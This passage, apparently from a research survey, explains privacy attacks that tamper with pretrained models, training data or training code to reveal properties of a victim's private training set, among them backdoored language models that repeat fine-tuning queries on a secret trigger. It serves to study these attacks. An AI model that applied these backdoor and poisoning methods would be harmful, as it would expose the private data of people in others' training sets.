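| 5 | 0.591 | −1.63 | 0.109 |

The weight ends at 0.109 if the man is in the data and at exactly 0.020 if he is not. The steps get smaller because the score moves closer to the correct label, so the final weight does not reliably indicate how many photographs of him there were. Tian and colleagues used the method only to tell presence from absence.

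If the man smiles in some photographs but not in others, the updates partly cancel out. After one of each, the weight would be 0.018. Someone who knows that it started at 0.020 can still see that it moved, but someone who doesn't would notice nothing unusual. In a gender classifier, the updates for one person can't cancel out this way, since all photographs of that person should have the same label.

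In a real upstream model, the secreting activation also won't be exactly zero for everyone except the man. Suppose it averages 0.1 on the other 9,995 photographs and the detector's errors on them are around 0.5, as often too high as too low. The updates from these photographs would mostly cancel out but would still typically move the weight by about 0.05, over half the effect of the five photographs of the man. The attacker therefore has to suppress the activation even for faces outside the upstream model's training set, which she does by adding varied photographs of other people to that set.

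The derivation also leaves out weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, give the update as

w ← (1 − d) · w − η · gradient

where d is the rate of decay. A weight with a zero gradient no longer stays the same, but shrinks by the same factor at each step. If d is 0.000005, then after 10,000 steps the untouched weight has fallen from 0.020 to 0.019. With the man in the data, it would end between 0.103 and 0.108, depending on when his photographs came up. The attacker can still tell the two cases apart, but she can no longer treat any change at all as proof that he is there. She should check instead whether all the secreting parameters have shrunk by the same factor, as they would if nothing but decay had affected them.

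Decay can have a much stronger effect with Adam, a popular training method that divides each weight's steps by the size of its past gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter point out that common software implemented decay by adding a penalty to the loss, so Adam rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. An untouched secreting parameter gets its only gradient from the penalty, which Adam enlarges into steps close to the full learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, this would bring a weight of 0.020 close to zero within about a hundred steps. The secreting parameters would then change whether or not the man was in the data. An attacker could still look for weights that are far from zero, because only photographs of him would have pushed them there. AdamW, the version that Loshchilov and Hutter recommend, doesn't rescale the decay, so untouched weights again shrink by a common factor.

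### Reading the finished model

Tian and colleagues tried five tests, which need different kinds of access to the downstream model.

| Test | Access | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter difference | White-box | The starting values of the secreting parameters |
| Variance | White-box | Nothing more |
| White-box meta-classifier | White-box | Shadow models and similar data |
| Confidence score | Black-box | Examples with the property |
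| Black-box meta-classifier | Black-box | Shadow models, similar data and the model's architecture |

The parameter difference test subtracts the starting values of the secreting parameters from their final values. A difference close to zero means that no example with the property was in the data. If the company fine-tuned layers that came with the upstream model, the attacker knows their starting values because she published them. She only needs the values for the first layer that the company trained.

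If the company added a new layer with random starting values, the attacker can use the variance test instead. The usual methods for choosing starting values keep their variance small. One common method sets the variance to 2 divided by the total number of the layer's inputs and outputs. For 1,280 inputs and two outputs, the variance is 0.0016 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Examples with the property move the secreting parameters away from these starting values and spread them out. In a two-class model, an update that raises the weights leading to one output lowers the weights leading to the other by the same amount, so the two groups move apart.

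The confidence score test works through an online service. The attacker submits pictures of the man and guesses that he was in the training data if the model classifies them with high confidence. This test is simple but not very reliable, because a model that never trained on the man can also give his pictures high scores by chance. In such a model, the secreting parameters still have their random starting values, which are multiplied by the large activations his pictures produce.

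For the black-box meta-classifier, the attacker fine-tunes copies of the manipulated upstream model to use as shadow models. Tian and colleagues improved an earlier version of this attack with "query tuning", a technique borrowed from research on detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model). The attacker starts with some pictures and adjusts them while she trains the meta-classifier, so that the shadow models' scores for them become as informative as possible. She adjusts the pictures using only her own models, so she needs nothing from the victim's model except its scores. The white-box meta-classifier is the one from the passive attack described earlier, which treats each layer's neurons as an unordered set.

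For each setting, the meta-classifiers used 320 shadow models with the property and 320 without it. The parameter difference and variance tests need no shadow models, but the attacker must still decide how large a difference or variance counts as a positive result. Tian and colleagues didn't consider attackers with label-only access.

### The experiments

The experiments covered three tasks on photographs of faces. For gender recognition, the upstream model was a MobileNetV2 (a small network designed for phones) trained to recognise 50 people. The victim trained only a new final layer. For smile detection and for classifying people as young, middle-aged or senior, the upstream models were ResNets trained on ImageNet. The victim left the layers before the fourth block unchanged and trained the rest.

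In all three tasks, one target property was the presence of a particular person. Tian and colleagues also tested whether the smile-detection data included any senior people and whether the age-prediction data included any Asian people. The victim's training set had 5,000 or 10,000 photographs, of which 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 150 had the property. For each of these 22 combinations of size and count, the researchers trained 32 downstream models with different random seeds. The upstream model, the victim and the attacker's shadow models used separate photographs.

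The table shows the AUC for training sets of 10,000.

| Task | Property | Normal model, 10 examples | Manipulated model, 10 examples | Normal model, 100 examples | Manipulated model, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender recognition | A particular person | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Smile detection | A particular person | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Age prediction | A particular person | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
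| Smile detection | Senior people | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Age prediction | Asian people | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

With a normal upstream model, the attacks could not reliably detect ten examples in 10,000. An AUC computed from 32 models in each group has a standard error of about 0.07 when the true value is 0.5, so the scores from 0.49 to 0.59 are compatible with guessing. Even the score of 0.65 for a hundred photographs of Asian people is only about two standard errors above chance. With a manipulated upstream model, the attacks were nearly perfect for four of the five properties when there were ten examples, and perfect for all five when there were a hundred.

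The white-box tests were the most sensitive. For gender recognition and age prediction, the parameter difference and variance tests had an AUC above 0.7 when just two of the 10,000 photographs had the property, and above 0.95 when at least twenty did. The difference test could not be used for gender recognition because the final layer was new. Knowing the starting values helped only slightly, so an attacker who can read the finished model's parameters loses little if the victim adds a new layer.

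The attack still worked through an online service, but it needed more examples. The black-box meta-classifier had an AUC above 0.9 when at least fifty of the 10,000 photographs had the property, and it outperformed the confidence score test. It also beat the white-box meta-classifier on smile detection and age prediction, even though the latter had access to the parameters. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is because the white-box meta-classifier works poorly on convolutional layers, which were among the layers the victim trained in those two tasks. The two meta-classifiers performed about equally well on gender recognition, where the victim trained only a fully connected layer.

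The attacker also doesn't need to know the size of the victim's training set. The victim trained on 5,000 photographs, and the results hardly changed whether the attacker's shadow models trained on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000. The AUC of the black-box meta-classifier was above 0.8 with at least twenty examples of the property and above 0.95 with at least fifty.

The manipulation reduced the upstream models' accuracy only slightly, if at all. The largest drop was 0.9 percentage points, from 69.7% to 68.8%, in the model built to detect Asian people, and two of the five manipulated models were slightly more accurate than the normal ones. The downstream models didn't lose accuracy, and most gained a few tenths of a point, which Tian and colleagues could not explain. The gain may have come from the manipulated models' extra training on photographs of faces, which could help with tasks that involve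 faces. There could also be errors on people with the property that don't show up in these averages. A downstream model that never trained on the man combines large activations with random weights when it processes a picture of him, so it may often misclassify him, and a company that tests its detector on pictures of other people would not notice.

### Two properties at once

An attacker can look for several properties by giving each one its own secreting activations. Tian and colleagues tested this on gender recognition, using two people and eight activations for each person. With 5,000 photographs in the training set, the variance test had an AUC above 0.85 for either person when at least ten showed that person, and above 0.95 when at least fifty did. The upstream model lost less than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

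They compared models trained on photographs of one of the two people with models trained on photographs of neither. This doesn't show whether photographs of the first person would also change the weights reserved for the second, which could make an attacker believe that both were present. They also didn't test more than two properties, so it is unclear how many a single upstream model could handle before its accuracy dropped.

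### How far the results extend

The results for named people come from very few targets. For both gender recognition and age prediction, the target was the person with the most photographs in the dataset, because the experiments needed separate pictures of the target for the upstream model, the victim and the shadow models. The attacker had hundreds of pictures of each target, which is realistic for a celebrity but not for most patients or customers.

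The number of downstream models also limits how precisely the experiments can measure the false-alarm rate. Each setting had only 32 models that lacked the property, so a test that produced no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. At that rate, an attacker who searched many models for one man could get mostly false alarms.

As with poisoning, the attacker has to choose the property in advance, here before she publishes the model. The attack also depends on how many layers the victim freezes. If the victim freezes more than the attacker expected, the secreting parameters are frozen too and record nothing. If the victim freezes fewer, the secreting activations may no longer stay at zero.

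The mechanism might still partly work in that second case. ResNet blocks end with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When its input is negative, ReLU also blocks the gradient through that activation, so an ordinary photograph would not directly adjust the weights that produce it. But the photograph would still change earlier layers through the other activations, and this could eventually make the secreting activation positive. It would take experiments to find out whether this happens in a typical fine-tuning run.

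No published work appears to have tested property inference with a manipulated upstream model when the victim trains every layer, or with models much larger than the ones in these experiments, which had roughly 3 to 22 million parameters. Huang and colleagues attacked language models with seven or eight billion parameters, but nobody had tampered with those models.

Research on other privacy attacks shows that tampering can survive full fine-tuning. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) modified two widely used models, one for images and one for text, to store individual training examples in their weights. They planted units that are inactive on almost all inputs. When an input x activates such a unit, the gradient for the unit's weights is x times the gradient for its bias, so dividing the first by the second recovers x. The update also switches the unit off for the rest of training,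 so later examples can't overwrite the stored one. Although the victims trained all the layers, Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable photographs and nearly complete sentences from the finished models.

Feng and Tramèr put their units in the first block of the network, where they respond to nearly raw input. Recognising a particular man in any pose takes many more layers, so the same design would not easily work for property inference. The design also reduced the models' accuracy on the victim's task, and in some runs a unit that failed to switch off could ruin the model. Feng and Tramèr also had a simpler goal, which was to find out whether one known example was in the training data. For this they made one activation large for that example and zero for everything else, nearly the same method that Tian and colleagues used. But when they tested this version on models trained with differential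 privacy, they kept most of the layers frozen.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, tested larger models and more ways of fine-tuning them. Their attacker wants to know whether particular records were in the fine-tuning data. For image models, she trains the pretrained model to do unusually badly on those records, so that fine-tuning on them causes a conspicuous improvement. For language models, she makes the model memorise the records, because fine-tuning will then make it forget any that are missing from the fine-tuning data. The table shows the AUC for the image model CLIP and a language model with 125 million parameters.

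| Model | What the victim trained | Normal upstream model | Manipulated upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All layers | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | Only the final layer | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Language model | All layers | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Language model | Small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Language model | LoRA with 4-bit weights | 0.58 | 0.70 |

LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models with less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that adjust their effect. *PreCurious* (2024) found that a manipulated language model can increase privacy risks even under methods like this, which had seemed fairly safe. Wen and colleagues repeated their attack on language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and found that larger models tended to leak more.

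The manipulation also exposed similar records that the attacker had not targeted. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent records, she identified 87% of the targeted records and 66% of the similar ones, compared with 5% when the upstream model was normal. This is directly relevant to property inference because it shows that tampering with a pretrained model can affect a whole type of record, even when all the layers are trainable. But in this test the attacker already had the records, whereas property inference concerns records she has never seen.

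## Shaping the upstream training set so that the property shows

The attack depends on keeping the secreting activations close to zero for everyone without the target property, including strangers in the victim's photographs. But the loss penalises those activations only on photographs in the upstream training set. When the target is one man, the model therefore has to learn from the upstream data to tell him apart from anyone the victim might have photographed.

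There is little room for error. Suppose that 20 of the victim's 5,000 photographs show the man, and that the secreting activations also respond to 1% of other people. About 50 photographs of other people would then change the secreting parameters, whether or not the man was in the data. That is more than twice the number of photographs that show him.

Models don't learn this distinction from ordinary upstream datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals, so a model can do well on it without telling one man from another. The face-recognition dataset in the gender-recognition experiments came closer, but it had only 50 people, with 400 training photographs each, and the target was not one of them. Tian and colleagues therefore added photographs to each upstream training set. The table gives the numbers.

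| Victim's task | Target property | Original upstream data | Added with the property | Added without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender recognition | A particular person | 20,000 photographs of 50 people | 342 | 1,710 |
| Smile detection | A particular person | ImageNet | 261 | 1,305 |
| Age prediction | A particular person | ImageNet | 342 | 1,710 |
| Smile detection | Senior people | ImageNet without faces | 3,000 | 15,000 |
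| Age prediction | Asian people | ImageNet without faces | 3,000 | 15,000 |

The added photographs and the victims' photographs both came from VGGFace2, a large collection covering about 9,000 people. For gender recognition and age prediction, the researchers could add at most 342 photographs of the target person, because they had set aside 250 others for the victims and 250 for the shadow models. Too few of that person's photographs had usable smile labels, so the smile-detection experiment used a different target, with fewer photographs.

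For the group properties, Tian and colleagues first removed every picture with a face from ImageNet, which includes people of all ages but has no age labels. Any pictures of older people left in would have been treated as lacking the property, so the loss would have penalised the secreting activations on them while encouraging the same activations on the 3,000 added photographs of seniors. Removing all the faces using other researchers' published face labels was easier than labelling everyone's age by hand. The experiments on particular people did not need this step, because a particular person is unlikely to appear in ImageNet by chance.

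Removing the faces may have reduced accuracy. The two manipulated models trained without ImageNet's faces were 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the normal models, while the two trained with them were 0.3 and 0.4 points more accurate. But the models without faces were also each trained on 18,000 added photographs, compared with 1,566 and 2,052 for the other two, so the removal may not be the only cause.

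### Too few examples with the property

Even after the additions, very few of the upstream examples have the property. ImageNet has about 3,750 other pictures for each of the 342 photographs of the man, and the face-recognition dataset has about 63 other pictures for each photograph of him.

Tian and colleagues report that training may fail to converge when the imbalance is large, and the form of the loss suggests why. They gave the two parts of the hidden loss equal weight, so raising the size of the secreting activations by one unit adds one unit to the penalty on each picture without the property and removes one unit from the penalty on each photograph of the man until his activations reach their target size. At first, the model cannot tell him from anyone else, so any change to the secreting activations affects all the pictures alike. With ImageNet, the push towards zero is then thousands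 of times as strong as the push away from it, and the activations may settle at zero for everyone, including him.

Tian and colleagues made more examples with the property by using mixup, a standard technique that creates a new training example by averaging two existing ones:

x̃ = μ · x₁ + (1 − μ) · x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are two pictures and μ is a number between 0 and 1. If μ is 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in one picture and 100 in the other has brightness 170 in the blend. In ordinary mixup, the labels are blended in the same proportion. The 342 photographs form 58,311 different pairs, each of which can be blended in many proportions. The blends make the property less rare in training, but they add no new poses or lighting conditions.

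The attacker can also start from a clean pretrained model instead of training from scratch. Tian and colleagues did this to speed up training. Starting from a pretrained model may also help with the imbalance, because the model already has features that distinguish pictures, but they did not test this. Wen and colleagues started from clean models in their attack on individual records, because training large models from scratch is expensive. Their tampering with the image model CLIP took only 1,000 training steps of 128 images each.

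### Examples without a valid label

Each upstream example also needs a label for the advertised task, but ImageNet has no class for photographs of a particular man. The attacker can leave the added photographs out of the ordinary loss, l_normal, and use them only in the hidden loss, l_t. Alternatively, she can create a temporary extra class for them, so that an ImageNet model trains with 1,001 classes. Before publishing the model, she would delete the weights that produce the extra class's score. This would leave the usual 1,000 outputs with their scores unchanged, and the earlier layers, which the victim reuses, would keep what they had learned from the extra class.

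Leaving the photographs out had a negligible effect on the upstream model's accuracy in every experiment, but the attack was usually weaker than with the temporary class. The temporary class noticeably affected accuracy in some cases, such as when the upstream task was face recognition. Tian and colleagues used the temporary class where its effect on accuracy was acceptable and left the photographs out elsewhere. They did not publish figures for the difference between the two methods.

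They also did not explain the trade-off, but the difference between the two upstream tasks may explain it. In an ImageNet model, a class of face photographs helps the earlier layers learn facial features, which the secreting activations can use, and few other classes look similar. In a face-recognition model, the other 50 classes are also faces. If all the added photographs went into one extra class, it would have 2,052 examples of many different people, compared with 400 for each of the 50 known people. Learning to separate such a varied class from the known people could easily make the model worse at recognising them.

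### Too little variety among examples without the property

The victim's photographs without the property could show almost anyone, but the upstream data contains only a narrow selection of such people. Tian and colleagues therefore add varied photographs of other people, which they call distribution augmentation. These are the photographs added without the property in the table above, and there are always five times as many of them as photographs added with it. For gender recognition, Tian and colleagues chose them at random from photographs of people outside the original 50, so they probably showed more than a thousand different people. In the ordinary loss, these photographs are treated like those of the target, with either a temporary class or no label.

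Tian and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the attack without the added photographs of other people. The victims trained on 5,000 photographs, of which up to 150 had the property. No test on the finished models reached an AUC of 0.86, and none reached 0.7 for gender recognition or smile detection. With distribution augmentation, they report AUCs above 0.9 once more than 20 of the photographs had the property. This must refer only to the better tests, because the white-box meta-classifier needed about 100 such photographs to stay above 0.9 in all three tasks.

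Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to secreting activations that remain too large on people without the property. The make-up of the upstream data suggests why. The smile-detection test concerned senior people, so ImageNet's faces had been removed. Without distribution augmentation, the 3,000 seniors were the only faces left for training, and the upstream model could keep its hidden loss low by responding to any face. Every photograph in the victim's data is of a face, so such a model would also respond to people without the property.

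In the gender-recognition test, the upstream dataset already had 20,000 photographs without the property, but they all showed the same 50 people. The model could therefore keep its hidden loss low by responding to anyone else. The victim's data contained none of the 50, so the secreting activations could have responded to all of it. The 1,710 extra photographs probably helped because they showed new people rather than because they enlarged the dataset.

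This doesn't explain why age prediction did better than the other two tasks without augmentation. Its target was Asian people, and ImageNet's faces had been removed for that task too, so a response to any face would have been just as easy to learn.

The ablation covers one property for each task. It leaves out the two experiments in which the target was a particular person and the upstream data was the full ImageNet. Distribution augmentation might matter less in those experiments, because ImageNet's own pictures of people would have trained the model, to some extent, not to respond to people other than the target.

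Tian and colleagues did not report results for ratios other than five to one, but their experiment with two target people hints that the exact ratio is not critical. The attack still worked well when they added 285 photographs of one target, 257 of the other and 1,425 of other people, which is only 2.6 photographs of other people for each photograph of a target.

A more serious limitation is that the added photographs came from the same collection as the victims', so the attacker suppressed the secreting activations on pictures with the same sources and style as the ones the victims would use. The researchers used different photographs for the upstream model and the victims, but they mention keeping the people separate only for the original 50. Some of the strangers in the victims' data may have been people on whom the attacker had already suppressed the activations. A real attacker would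 have to guess what kind of photographs a victim will use. If the victim trains a detector on security-camera footage, for instance, the footage might trigger activations that publicity photographs do not. The attacker can at least test the upstream model on photographs from several sources before she publishes it.

### How strong the response should be

The attacker must also choose λ, which sets how large the secreting activations must be, relative to the other activations, on examples with the property. Tian and colleagues tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 20, again with 5,000 photographs in the victim's training set. The table gives the upstream models' accuracy on their advertised tasks, in per cent.

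| Experiment | Normal model | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender recognition, a particular person | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 64.1 |
| Smile detection, senior people | 73.2 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Age prediction, Asian people | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 |

The attack worked over a wide range of λ values. For gender recognition, the AUC was above 0.9 with at least ten examples of the property when λ was between 1 and 10. For the other two tasks, it was above 0.9 with at least twenty examples when λ was between 5 and 20.

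When λ was 20, the gender-recognition attack failed completely, with an average AUC of 0.50. The upstream model also lost almost 29 percentage points of accuracy, which would put off most potential victims. When λ was 1, the average AUC was 0.84. For a λ of 5, Tian and colleagues give two different averages, 0.94 and 0.89. One is probably a slip, and 0.89 may be the average for a λ of 10. With either average, 5 is a better choice than 1 or 20.

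Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between the two losses, in which the hidden loss disrupts training on the advertised task and neither goal is met. They suggest that the gender-recognition model, a MobileNetV2, is too small to meet such a demanding target and still recognise faces. Results for the smile-detection model, a larger ResNet, generally kept improving as λ rose.

The design of MobileNetV2 may also have contributed. The standard version caps each activation at 6, so the 16 secreting activations have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 24. When λ is 5, the penalty on a photograph of the man disappears only if the other 1,264 activations have a combined size of 4.8 or less. When λ is 20, the limit is 1.2. Once the secreting activations reach the cap, the model can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the other activations,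 which it needs for the advertised task. A standard ResNet has no cap, so its secreting activations can keep growing. If the cap is the reason, the safe range of λ depends on the type of network as well as its size.

Wen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how strongly they tampered with CLIP. The more accurate they kept the model, the less it leaked about the targeted records.

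### How many activations to use

Tian and colleagues tried 8, 16, 32 and 64 secreting activations out of 1,280 for gender recognition, and 1, 4, 8 and 16 channels out of 256 for the other tasks. Results generally improved as the number increased, then got worse when it became too large, but the attack worked at every setting. The AUC was above 0.9 with at least 20 examples of the property for gender recognition and smile detection, and with at least 50 for age prediction. The choice of activations made no significant difference.

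They again blame interference with the advertised task for the decline at large numbers of secreting activations, but the upstream accuracies don't support this. With 64 secreting activations, the gender-recognition model was 92.8% accurate, the same as the normal model. In the other two tasks, accuracy varied by at most 0.2 percentage points across the four settings.

Another possible reason is that λ sets the combined size of the secreting activations, so each one can be smaller when there are more of them. If λ is 5, each secreting activation has to be about 63 times as large as a typical non-secreting one when there are 8 of them, but only about 22 times as large when there are 64. Each secreting parameter then changes less when the victim trains on an example with the property.

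Tian and colleagues also tried different weights for the parts of the hidden loss, including weights set automatically, but saw no significant improvement. Of the choices they measured, adding varied photographs of other people mattered most. Without these photographs, the attack was unreliable at every setting they tested, whereas λ and the number of activations only had to fall within a broad range. They did not measure the separate effects of mixup and of starting from a clean model, so it is unclear how much the attack depends on either.

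### Later work on upstream data

No later study appears to have examined how to choose upstream data for property inference. Research on tampering with pretrained models has since focused mostly on individual records. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wen and colleagues with first moving privacy attacks from the fine-tuning data to the pretrained weights, although Tian and colleagues had done so a year earlier.

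Several of these attacks on records also depend on how closely the attacker's data resembles the victim's. In *PreCurious*, the attacker prepares a language model by training it on text from the victim's field, such as medicine or finance. *PreCurious* simulated this by splitting one dataset between attacker and victim, and tested whether the attack relied on passages that appeared in both parts. The attack worked better when the shared passages were removed from the attacker's text than when only those passages were kept, so the attacker needs similar text but not the victim's own sentences. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) criticises an earlier attack for needing data from the same distribution as the victim's. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) makes a similar assumption in an attack on federated fine-tuning, but acknowledges that a real attacker may have only general knowledge of the victim's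 data.

Distribution augmentation keeps the hidden response from spreading to examples without the property. Attacks on individual records can also affect examples they were not meant to. *Forget to Flourish* reports that making a model memorise the targeted records in advance also makes it overfit records the victim never used, which makes them harder to distinguish from records the victim did use.

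*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* shows that the attacker's data does not always have to resemble the victim's. Before publishing a language model, the attacker trains it to repeat queries from its training data when it receives a secret instruction and the first word of a query. The attacker's data consisted of 5,000 general instructions. The victims then fine-tuned the model on two other datasets, one of which included financial questions. Over 99% of the victims' queries were absent from the attacker's data, but the model still learned to repeat them.

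The attacker also trains the model on negative examples. If no query in her data starts with a given word, she trains the model to reply that it has seen none. After fine-tuning, she can use these replies, along with how often the model repeats itself, to judge whether any of the victim's queries start with that word. This is a simple existence test, with the first word as the property. It was 50% to 63% accurate for models without the backdoor and 67.5% to 82% accurate for models with it. The study does not show how much the negative examples contributed.

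The two methods differ in what the upstream model has to learn. The language model learns a general instruction to repeat its training data, and fine-tuning on the victim's queries supplies the content to repeat. An image model meant to detect one man has to recognise him before the victim's training begins, so its upstream data must show what distinguishes him from other people.

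## Comparing the ways of amplifying a property

An attacker can make a property leak by supplying data, publishing a pretrained model, joining the training when several organisations train a model together, or writing the code that the victim trains with. The last two give the attacker opportunities that the first two do not, because a participant in joint training sees the model while it is still changing, and training code handles the private data directly.

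### Steering a model that several parties train together

Hospitals that cannot share patient records can still train a model jointly by exchanging updates to it. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, studied what one participant can learn about the others' data from these updates. In the simpler of their two settings, each participant downloads the current model, computes a gradient on one batch of its own data and sends the gradient to a server. The server adds up the gradients and updates the model.

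A dishonest participant saves a copy of the model after every round. If θₜ is the list of parameters after round t, then

others' update = (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − her own update

With only two participants, the attacker has the update that the other participant computed from a single batch. To interpret it, she computes the current model's gradients on batches of her own photographs, some with the target property and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart. She needs no shadow models because she already has the real model. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average, without a graphics processor.

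This attack is passive because the attacker trains as she should. It worked well with two participants. Melis and colleagues chose tasks and properties with little correlation (between −0.12 and 0.16), such as gender recognition and whether people wear sunglasses. Half of the other participant's batches contained only examples with the property, and the attack picked these out with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.0. In a harder test, only half the photographs in a batch showed a particular person, and the AUC was still above 0.8 for three of the five people tested.

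Text models leaked in a simpler way. They stored a list of numbers for each word, and training on a batch changed only the lists for the words in that batch. An attacker could therefore see which words each batch contained and infer almost perfectly what kind of doctor a batch of reviews was about. Although nobody designed them to, the numbers for a rare word behave much like secreting parameters.

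In the active attack, the dishonest participant adds a second output to her own copy of the model, which predicts whether an example has the property. She trains her copy on both tasks at once with the loss

L = α · L_main + (1 − α) · L_property

and sends the resulting updates to the server. Both outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so the shared model gradually learns features that separate examples with the property from the rest. The other participants then compute their gradients with those features. She needs examples with labels for both tasks.

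This helps because a weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the activation, the same rule that Tian and colleagues exploit. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.6 for a particular man and 0.5 for everyone else, and every photograph in a batch has an error of 0.5. The average gradient is 0.275 if half the batch shows him and 0.25 if none of it does, which is easy to miss. If the active attack changes the activations to 0.9 for him and 0.1 for everyone else, the two averages become 0.25 and 0.05.

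Melis and colleagues tested the active attack with two participants and a gender classifier. The target person appeared in just one of the other participant's batches, in half of its photographs. With their usual batch size of 32, that is sixteen photographs. The AUC rose as they put more weight on the property. (Their formula and their results seem to use α in opposite ways. They describe α = 0 as the passive attack and report that the AUC rose with α, so in the experiment α must be the weight on the property loss.)

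It is less clear how well the attack would work in a large group. Melis and colleagues tested only the passive version with more than two participants. On the two face tasks, its AUC fell to about 0.8 with 12 participants and dropped further with more. The attack held up better on text, where some review authors remained identifiable with 30 participants. A decline is expected when the attacker sees only the sum of the updates. If the honest participants' updates vary independently, the noise in their sum grows with the square root of their number, so a thousand participants produce about 32 times as much noise as one. An active attacker's own influence on the shared features would also be a smaller part of the total.

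The second setting is closer to how companies train models on users' phones. Each participant trains on its whole dataset in every round, and the server averages the resulting models. With three and five participants, the passive attack detected two people whose photographs made up 80% of one participant's data, but it missed two others. Melis and colleagues suggest that inference fails when the model does not separate the relevant features internally. The active attack is meant to make the model separate them. They seem to have tested it on one of the two people the passive attack missed, but they didn't test it in this setting.

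An attacker who participates in training can also find out when a property appears, which nobody can infer from a finished model. In one test, a participant with photographs of the target person joined after 250 rounds, and the attacker's classifier responded almost at once. If the attacker knows who joined at that point, she also knows who probably has the photographs. Otherwise, she may learn only that some participant has them.

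### Malicious training code

Many organisations train models with code that somebody else wrote. Chen and Pattabiraman, of the University of British Columbia, consider a provider who supplies such code to machine learning non-experts with sensitive data, such as clinical records. The provider cannot access the training run and can only query the finished model. The attack still identified more than 99% of the training records on average, with very few false positives, and the models' accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. Common privacy audits also failed to detect the compromised models' extra leakage.

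That attack reveals membership. *Code-Poisoning Property Inference Attacks*, a paper from July 2026, applies code poisoning to property inference.

Malicious training code is well placed to amplify a property because it runs on the private data. An attacker who poisons data or manipulates an upstream model has to make ordinary training leave a trace of the property, whereas malicious code could count the examples with the property and hide the total in the model. For 10,000 photographs, the total fits into 14 bits, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The code could store these bits in the weights, or train the model on 14 secret pictures, with each label encoding one bit. An attacker with label-only access could then recover the exact count by querying the 14 pictures, provided the model memorised them. Counting is trivial if the data has a column for the property. If the property is the presence of one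 man's face, the code would have to include a face recogniser, which would be harder to hide.

Research on stealing records suggests that storing a number in a model would be easy, since a count takes up far less space than a training example such as a photograph. Feng and Tramèr cite work from 2017 in which tampered training code made a model leak its training data. GradLock, the attack in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), writes whole training examples into the weights. It chooses their positions by a fixed rule, so that the attacker can find them, and masks gradients selectively during training. The examples could still be recovered after quantisation and pruning, two common ways to make a model smaller.

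Malicious code can also search for targets the attacker did not know about. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) hides an attack in the code that accompanies a language model. While the victim fine-tunes the model, the code looks for rare, random-looking secrets in the data and prepares the model to reveal them, character by character, in response to a trigger. The attack needs no special weights and no prior knowledge of the secrets. Malicious code could also measure many properties and report only the surprising ones, whereas a poisoner must choose a property in advance.

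### Backdoors that leak single records

In the two *Privacy Backdoors* papers described earlier, both from April 2024, the attacker also tampers with a pretrained model, but Feng and Tramèr reconstruct single training examples, and Wen and colleagues test whether particular records were in the training data. These results are easy to mistake for evidence about property inference because the attacker is in the same position as in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

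Feng and Tramèr's design shows why the goals differ. Each of their "data traps" captures whichever example activates it. A trap should respond to more than one example in the dataset but, on average, far less than one per batch, because two examples that activate it in the same batch get mixed up. With 10,000 photographs in batches of 100, it should respond to more than 0.01% of examples but much less than 1%. The attacker needs only a rough idea of how inputs are distributed to set this rate, and she doesn't choose what the captured examples have in common.

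She could try to infer a property from the training examples she captures. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens from image and text models. If fifty captured examples were a random sample, she could estimate a 50% share with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is more accurate than most passive attacks on classifiers. But if ten photographs in 10,000 showed a particular man, fifty examples would have only about a 5% chance of including one. She would need almost 700 for an even chance. Tian and colleagues' manipulated model responds only to the man, so their attack works even if the other 9,990 photographs leave no trace.

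The attack by Wen and colleagues needs less access because the attacker only queries the finished model, but she must already have the records she asks about. On the medical dataset MIMIC-IV, tampering raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.99. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of absent records, the attack identified 93% of the records present, compared with 2% for a normal upstream model. An attacker with a list of everyone who might be in a training set could use this test to count the women in the set. Feng and Tramèr call the two kinds of backdoor incomparable because theirs does more damage but is harder to mount.

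### The routes side by side

The table shows what each way of amplifying a property has achieved. The figures come from different tasks and use different measures, so they are not a ranking.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Access she needs afterwards | Rarest property detected | Shadow models | What the victim could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Nothing | Parameters, scores or labels, depending on the attack | In classifiers, mostly shares that differ by 0.2 or more; in image generators, some rare properties | 0 to 1,600 | At most, unusual queries |
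| Poisoned victim data | Part of the training set | Scores or labels | A census group that makes up 0.05–0.2% of the data | Up to 8 with SNAP; 50 to 1,000 with the earlier attack | Mislabelled records and slightly worse predictions |
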